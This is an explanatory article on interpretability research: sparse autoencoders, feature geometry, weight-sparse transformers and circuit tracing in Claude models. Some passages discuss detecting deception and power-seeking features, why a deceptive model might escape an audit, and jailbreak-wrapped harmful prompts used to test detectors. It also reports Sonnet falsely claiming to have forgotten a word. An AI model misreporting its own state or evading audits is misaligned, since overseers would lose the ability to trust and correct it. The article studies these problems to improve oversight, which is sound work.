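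It is less clear whether networks also compute in superposition, performing more operations than they have neurons. One toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in its training task, and the advantage disappears without the mixing. This result fits Cammarata's view of neurons and Linsefors's view of the residual stream equally well.

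Overlap in the residual stream matters because circuits consist of connections as well as neurons. One neuron affects a later one by writing to the stream, and the later neuron reads whatever lies along its own direction. If the direction one neuron writes happens to overlap with the direction another reads, the weights imply a connection that has no purpose, like the reading of 0.31 that a neighbour gets in the pentagon. A researcher reading the weights between two neurons has to decide whether the connection is real or interference, and even knowing what both neurons represent doesn't always settle this.

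### From readable neurons to readable combinations

Nanda's broader objection is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately silly example in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. A label describes what makes a neuron fire, which doesn't determine what the rest of the network does with the signal. Head Topics also attributes to Nanda the argument that a full explanation has to show how neurons connect to form circuits, but other coverage attributes it to the researcher Jacob Hilton.

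More labels alone would not close this gap. In the small network described at the start, the same complete and correct set of labels for A and B fits all three versions, although each version computes something different.

That case involves combining only two neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 on each token, which makes around 41 billion pairs. Most pairs will not interact in any way that matters, but the labels don't show which ones do. Behaviour that depends on many small contributions is even harder to explain. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found this kind of difficulty in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Patterns of activity across many neurons gave a more complete account of the network than its most important single neurons did, and people in a user study found the patterns easier to interpret.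 AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits for clean neurons, so the result may differ for a modern network.

Cammarata expects the large number of neurons to make networks easier to interpret. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. So he thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than just the part someone cares about. He also suggests that studying neurons and their connections might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this highly speculative.

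He also warns against searching a model for one particular concept. He thinks that "deception" is a useful starting point, but that the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure, which people can discover only by looking. An auditor could therefore search a deceptive model in which every neuron was correctly labelled and find none marked "deception".

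## Dictionaries of features extracted from large language models

Long before Cammarata's essay, researchers who thought single neurons could not be interpreted had begun looking for the overlapping directions that superposition implies. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which builds a dictionary of these directions for translating activations into concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

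An SAE's encoder takes some of a model's activations, such as the residual stream for one token, and computes a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list corresponds to a candidate feature, and the number there is that feature's activation. The decoder has one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds the results to rebuild the original activations.

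Training adjusts both parts to lower a loss with two terms. If every direction has length 1, the loss is

squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes feature activity. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every input over thousands of features, which would be no easier to read than the original. The penalty uses the sum instead of the number of active features because that number changes in jumps, which makes it harder to train on.

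Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly by using 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or by using 5 of the third alone. With λ at 1, the loss is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Lowering its activation to 4.5 reduces the total loss further, to 4.75, even though the reconstruction becomes (2.7, 3.6), which has a squared error of 0.25.

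An encoder could produce that 4.5 by multiplying the two inputs by 1.5 and 1.125, adding the products and a bias of −4.5, and applying a ReLU. For (3, 4), this gives 4.5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 4.5. For (3, 0) or (0, 4), it gives zero, and the other two features represent the input.

If the first two directions in the example stood for "red" and "car", the loss would favour a separate feature for red cars, even if the model itself doesn't use one.

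### Up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

By late 2023, Anthropic had extracted readable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and made dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with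 about 12 million working features.

The dictionaries included features for famous people, countries, sarcasm, flattery and security flaws in code. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. It also responded to text about the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. To check labels like this, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features for how well the text matched the description. Strong activations matched well, while weak ones were often on related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had more trouble measuring cases in which a feature stayed off although its concept was present.

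They also checked whether the features simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly chosen features also scored as more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons when Claude 3 Opus wrote and tested the descriptions. Cammarata's audit suggests that neuron descriptions from that period were poor, so this comparison may overstate the SAE's advantage.

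### Turning features up and down

A feature that people can interpret might have no effect on the model, so Templeton and colleagues tested individual features by setting them to artificial values while Sonnet ran. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural activation, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The most careful of these tests concerned errors in code. One feature was active on coding mistakes, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in each of three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers set this feature to three times its natural maximum, Sonnet predicted an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers.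 When the researchers turned it up on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet gave the result as 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

One case was closer to a safety application. When asked to forget a word, Sonnet claimed it had, though a transformer cannot forget text that is still in its context. The researchers looked at which features were active just before the reply and found one for inner conflict. Turning it up made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. They note that they might not have thought to look for inner conflict in advance.

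These experiments force features far outside their normal range, perhaps into states that ordinary text never produces. They show that a feature can push the model in the expected direction, but they are weaker evidence of what it does at normal strength. Ablation, setting a feature to zero, gives better evidence of that. For the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', the researchers ablated each active feature in turn. The two with the largest effect on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were features for wanting to be alone and for sadness. Some of the most active features, such as one for the word "alone", were less useful for explaining the prediction, so strong activation does not necessarily mean a feature is important.

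Templeton and colleagues were cautious in interpreting the features they found for deception and power-seeking. A model needs some concept of lying to follow the plot of a novel, so finding a deception feature is weak evidence that the model itself lies.

### What the dictionaries left out

Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rarity explains most such gaps. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. With 12 million working features, that is about one mention per 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

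A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it, because several features can describe the concept jointly. For example, the features "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. A search for a rare and dangerous concept could therefore fail, since the person searching would have to know which combination to look for.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct also matters more than its percentage suggests. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 and ran the model with the reconstruction in place of one layer's activations. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. A tenfold increase in computing power improves the loss modestly,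 but that improvement accounts for much of the difference between one generation of models and the next. A dictionary that fails to capture it may best describe the abilities that earlier models already had.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

The features also change with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it means that no dictionary size is obviously the correct one.

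A related problem, absorption, follows from the loss, which penalizes total activation. Suppose a model represents the word "short" with two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the word and one for words that begin with S. Using both features takes a total activation of 2, while a single feature that points between them needs only 1.41. The SAE therefore tends to include "begins with S" in the feature for "short", and the general S feature stays off for that word. Someone reading the S feature would see it activate on most words that begin with S but not on a few, for no visible reason. A feature for deception could likewise fail to activate on one common kind of deception.

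The features an SAE finds also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. An older design, with a penalty like Anthropic's, gave more consistent features. Heap and colleagues (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*) trained SAEs on transformers that still had their random starting weights. In automated tests, the features scored about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so a readable feature is not evidence that the model learned a concept. This result counts against readability scores more than against the steering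 experiments, since a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore do well at reconstruction, which it is trained for, and still learn a mostly wrong dictionary.

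### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests, and reported the results in 2025. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the residual stream by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The SAE version could use only one feature or a small set.

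The model was Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some test prompts hid a harmful request inside an unfamiliar jailbreak, which is text written to get around a model's refusals. Others put harmful wording in a harmless task, such as finding synonyms. The researchers expected the SAE to do well on these prompts, because a detector built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

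The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe given only the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one given the original activations, so the reconstruction was missing some of the relevant information.

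The SAE did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt was a question-mark feature, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed the flaw, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose such flaws too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group writes that they were repeatedly misled at first by promising results for SAEs, and that the SAEs' advantage vanished once they found a strong alternative.

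Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research lower priority because of several failures, including other groups' attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer them, and because researchers had found few successes. They did not think SAEs were useless.

Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the results with the team online, doubted that the experiment tested SAEs at all. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give better detectors, because a rule built from a few concepts does not necessarily generalize best to new cases. Another commenter noted that the probe learns the human definition of harm from labelled examples, whereas an SAE is meant to find the model's own concept, which might differ slightly. Both points are fair, but they also limit how useful an SAE can be to a company that wants to detect harm as people define it.

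### Partial knowledge or a complete account

The team developed this reasoning into a general programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems, with measurable tasks to check progress. The team would use whatever method works, including a linear probe or simply asking the model questions. Barez and colleagues treat this pragmatic approach and the ambitious search for complete understanding as separate research orientations.

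In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that models may solve problems in ways people would not think to look for, as the network that added numbers by rotating circles did. A probe detects only the concepts its designer chooses to test for. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers first looked for "black" and "white" pieces, but the network represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood only if knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

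Completeness matters most to those who hope for enumerative safety, which means listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous. A partial list is not enough, because it might leave out something dangerous. The need for a complete list is real, but it is not evidence that an SAE, or any other method, can produce one. Smith and colleagues doubt that a single true set of concepts exists. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that pursuing a more ambitious SAE programme is still reasonable for anyone with a promising direction, as long as they don't mistake this for confidence in current SAEs.

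Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He expects only about 35% of its value to come from discovering unexpected problems. He expects more from cases where nobody can collect data that separates good reasoning from bad. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. Marks and his colleagues removed that dependence by having people choose which SAE features to switch off, without using any examples in which gender failed to predict profession. Deleting gendered words later proved to work well on the same task, which he concedes makes the success less impressive.

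By late 2026, the remaining uses of SAEs are mostly exploratory. People can use them to form hypotheses about odd behaviour and find flaws in training data, but must then test the results by other means. Related tools supply the features in attribution graphs. SAEs also have some commercial use. Goodfire reported in October 2025 that it had worked with the Japanese company Rakuten on SAE-based detectors of personal data.

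### Concepts on curves and surfaces

Some of the failures may come from the assumption that each concept is a single direction. The network that added numbers did not fit this assumption, because it placed numbers around circles. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026) collects many other cases, including language models that place the days of the week and the months on loops, and historical years along a smooth curve.

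The shape of a representation matters for controlling a model through its activations. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car moving in a valley, and found that the model represented the car's position along a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill. When the activation instead moved in a straight line between two points on the curve, it passed through regions that the model did not use, and the predicted image became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

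An SAE handles such shapes awkwardly. Suppose the twelve hours of a clock lie on a circle of radius 1. With one feature per hour, rebuilding any hour would take a total activity of 1. Four features pointing to 12, 3, 6 and 9 could also rebuild every hour, but 1 o'clock would take a total activity of 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37. If the dictionary has room, the penalty on activity favours twelve separate features, and none of them shows that the hours form a circle.

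Goodfire found a similar case in a real language model, where words that rhyme roughly with "ore" lay on a curve, with close rhymes such as "door" at one end and poor ones such as "wire" at the other. The SAE rebuilt this curve from 23 features with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, and the sides of triangles. Several labels were accurate for one stretch of the curve, but a reader would not guess from the labels that the curve represented rhyme.

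Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* tested this on artificial data containing known shapes, such as spheres and doughnuts. Depending on how many features the SAE could use at once, it either gave each spot on a shape its own feature, as with the twelve hours, or described the whole shape with a few shared features, as with the four. SAEs trained on real networks fell between the two, with features that covered overlapping regions of different sizes. Goodfire calls this dilution. Features that cover the same shape activate in related patterns, so Goodfire could group them by those patterns and recover whole curves from Llama 3.1 8B that the individual features' labels did not show.

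Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design assumes something about how a model encodes concepts, and that this limits which concepts it can detect. Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) changes the assumption by building dictionaries from blocks of directions that activate together, with training limiting the number of active blocks. In the image model DINOv3, one block represented arches, and moving through the block's space went smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. Across 32,000 blocks, the typical concept used two to four dimensions.

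The method also changed the understanding of InceptionV1, the classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers had long known that some of its neurons each detect curves at a particular angle. A single block captured the whole range of angles, which both the neurons and ordinary SAE features had split up. The block also explained why some of those neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Each neuron's label was correct, but the labels left out the variable that the group encoded.

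The figure of two to four dimensions is less certain. A method that allows up to 16 dimensions per concept might merge several simple concepts that usually appear together. Fel and colleagues also measured the figure only in vision models, and they think it may result from the three-dimensional world that images depict. Finding a shape also doesn't show what the network does with it. Goodfire has one example of how a language model uses a shape, in which part of Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers by manipulating circular representations of them.

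## Language models trained with most connections removed

If dense connections are what make networks hard to understand, a network with very few connections should be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, which has the same effect as removing the connections, and compared them with ordinary "dense" models, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero. (Mixture-of-experts models count as dense in this sense.)

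### Training and pruning

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code that OpenAI's larger models had written. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update is large enough. The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read and write only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, so spreading one concept over many neurons would use up connections needed elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point. This helped a little by itself, so removing connections may not account for the whole effect.

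Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, one number in an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one place where a component reads or writes a number in the residual stream. Nodes are much smaller than the whole heads in the GPT-2 circuit. A second round of training set the switches to get low error on the task with as few nodes as possible. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activation over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They measured a circuit's size by the number of connections between its remaining nodes.

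### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. Four of the nodes do most of the computation. The model receives an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as one token.

| Part | What it carries |
|---|---|
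| Detector neuron, first MLP | Positive for either kind of opening quotation mark |
| Type neuron, first MLP | Positive for a double mark, negative for a single one |
| Key in one attention head, layer 10 | The detector's signal, which shows where the opening mark is |
| Value in the same head | The type neuron's signal, which the head copies |

The last token's query is a constant, so the head attends to any token with a large key. If the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, the mark gets about 94% of the attention. If the type neuron is at 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head adds about 0.94 or −0.94 to the last token's residual stream. A positive number raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative one raises that of the single mark.

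Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation. The quotation circuit still did the task almost perfectly when they froze every other node at its average value. Across the tasks, freezing only the nodes in the circuits badly damaged the models' performance. The researchers also tested the claim that the query is a constant. Replacing the query with a fixed number on all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

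The four parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. In a dense model with 2,048 numbers per token, the usual width in these experiments, a single neuron would have 4,096 connections. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following its connections, without knowing the task in advance. However, they chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day.

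### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head gives every opening bracket a positive value and averages these values over all the tokens so far. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

This method is flawed because the average depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes both. In 40 tokens they give 0.05, so the model closes only one. An unmatched bracket earlier in the text should cause the opposite mistake.

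Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a simple list twice, and the full, unpruned model closed long nested lists only once. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so a sparse model's circuit could be used to predict a weakness in models whose own circuits nobody had studied. This is some evidence that dense models count brackets in a similar way, although models that use other methods could also fail on long lists.

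### Circuit size, ability and cost

Averaged across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits further but made it worse at predicting text. Adding units while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

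Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the irregular patterns that remain when most weights are zero. Training also has to calculate updates for weights that will end up at zero, and many neurons stop activating on any input.

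Gao and colleagues could not scale their models far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, whereas frontier models can have trillions of parameters. They do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They hope to build a series of sparse models that reaches the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and use the circuits as a guide to what to look for in larger models.

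### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

The pruning method searches for any small set of nodes that can do the task, but the full model may do it differently. Jacob Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and examined this problem in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. In two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. In the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of connections, so the reduction isn't just a result of each node having fewer connections.

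Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task: writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Training would not have taught the full model to do this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. By comparison, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about ten nodes. Pruning can therefore create a behaviour by removing the parts of the model that prevent it. It can also change what a node responds to. In one circuit, a node responded to female names, although it responded to male names in the full model.

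The clearest failure came from sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by ignoring Leo and choosing the opposite of Mia's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits from the 77 successful pruning runs gave it a probability near zero, as this shortcut would. A researcher with one of those circuits would have a readable explanation that predicted the wrong pronoun for half of the possible gender combinations.

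Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which produced smaller circuits than replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. Averages might have been more faithful, but Drori estimates that the "he" or "she" task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on other, randomly chosen text. Drori criticizes pruning rather than sparse training, but the ratio of 16 depends on pruning, so its size will remain uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter method.

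### From sparse models to dense ones

Even a perfect account of a sparse model would not explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention layer and MLP, one bridge translated the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translated them back. Training rewarded accurate translations and matching the dense model's answers when a calculation started in one model and finished in the other.

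Gao and colleagues then used the sparse model to choose changes to the dense one. When they switched the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single closing mark. Changing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon also made the dense model more likely to write one, but the effect was weaker. These results show that the dense model has directions that carry roughly the same information, but not that it computes the information in the same steps. A linear probe might have found the same directions. The researchers call the results preliminary.

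Another approach is to remove connections from a model that has already been trained. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this for attention in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. Attention normally gives every earlier token at least a small weight. For each pair of tokens in each attention head, they added a gate that either lets information through or blocks it completely. They then trained the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss near its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%.

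The circuits also became smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to explain 90% of its preference for the right answer when copying a string of letters, and nine in the sparse version. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. A dense model evidently doesn't need most of its attention connections to predict text well. But the extra training changed the model, so the nine heads don't explain what the original 61 did. This would matter less if a company deployed the sparse version, because the explanation would describe the model in use. The MLPs stayed dense, though, so a large part of each calculation would be as hard to read as before.

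*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of the extra training. It approximates each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which places a new set of units, each with few connections, between the original inputs and outputs. The researchers applied it to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and adjusted the remaining weights. The resulting model matched a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, but used less than 1% as much text. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix at a time.

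The comparison model they trained from scratch also did worse on a basic test of whether a model depends on its circuits. Removing the circuits did little or no harm on two of four tasks, including the one with Mary and John. That model kept about a third of its weights, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so this is weak evidence against more extreme sparsity.

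Removing weights after training may not simplify a model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that vision transformers with many of their weights removed have circuits with far fewer weights, but only because the whole model has fewer. The circuits use at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before. Gao and colleagues may have had more success because their models had to learn with few weights from early in training.

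### Harder tasks

The 20 tasks cover very little of what even a small sparse model does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, affected predictions near words such as "called" and "shouted". They accepted a rule only if it reliably accounted for about three-quarters of the weight's effect on new text.

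By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from a sparse model by Gao and colleagues had an explanation, as did 9.6% of those from a sparse model by Drori, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. Weights in the sparse models are therefore much easier to explain, but most still have no explanation. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Harder behaviour also involves more parts. In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 announcement on the Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry for a model's high-level goals, which presumably needs far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper's circuits already become less tidy on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues have only a partial explanation for the variable task, where the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or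 a string. They also left 48 neurons and 11 attention channels that seemed redundant out of the bracket circuit, and these have 1,217 connections to the rest of the model.

Other sparse models are too small to settle the question. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a five-layer sparse model trained on children's stories as a test bed for interpretability methods. Its neurons track grammar, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, but according to the paper, a model of this size is not capable of abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if the method works, and think people may need AI systems to interpret these circuits. They also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

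## Tracing single answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers train sparse models to be readable, but this doesn't explain why an existing commercial model gave a particular answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that leave the commercial model unchanged and trace its answers through a more readable copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model released in October 2024.

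### A readable copy of the model

The copy, or replacement model, keeps the original attention heads but swaps the MLPs for a transcoder. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Its features can therefore take the place of the MLP's neurons in the calculation.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the chains of features a person has to follow. One prompt asked for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. Separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each passing on much the same signal, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. But it hid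 a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and Haiku may contain such loops.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and its reconstruction error is about 22%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the error was about 12%. When the researchers ran the copy of that smaller model by itself, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was at least 80% confident. Barez and colleagues caution that this result comes from a small model and short texts, so the figure for a large model could be different.

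### From one prompt to a graph

A copy that gives a different answer from the original half the time can't explain the original's answers, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record how each head divides its attention, the factors that normalisation uses, and the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. In the copy, they fix the attention and normalisation at these values and add the gaps back as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. These corrections force the copy to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

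Fixing these values makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, equal to the first feature's activation times a weight. Suppose a feature for Texas receives 2 from a Dallas feature (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 1 from a feature for states, and 0.5 from an error node. The total is 3.5. If this is above the Texas feature's threshold, its activation is 3.5, of which the Dallas feature contributed 2. If attention could vary, the Dallas feature might also change how much of its own signal reached the later token, and the contributions would no longer simply add.

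Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences. A pruning program removes those that matter least to the output, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes, which together explain about 20% less of the behaviour. The resulting attribution graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher then groups similar features by hand.

The graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital. When the researchers pushed the Dallas features to negative values, Haiku output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". The graph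 also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so Haiku seems to work out the state and use a memorised shortcut at the same time.

These tests support the main steps in a graph, but they are coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often more strongly than would happen naturally, and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

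Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the causes of "rabbit", they found important ones at the line break, before the second line began. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for several possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to settle on a rhyme only at the last word, since a language model writes one token at a time.

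When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The chosen word also affected the rest of the line. The graph for "like", in the middle of the line, included the "rabbit" features, which activated features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording at that point to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. In a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant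 green".

Someone who could read the features at a line break could therefore forecast how the next line was likely to end before Haiku had written any of it. The forecast might include several words, because features for more than one can be active. Often no forecast would be possible, since the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have had no feature for the word, or Haiku may not have chosen one in advance. The planned word also helps explain the words before it, so a full explanation of why Haiku wrote "like" has to mention "rabbit", which comes three words later.

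### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. In the graph for 36 + 59, several paths run in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit, with a feature for "6 plus 9" leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer, so the estimate can be off by a few units as long as the last digit is exact.

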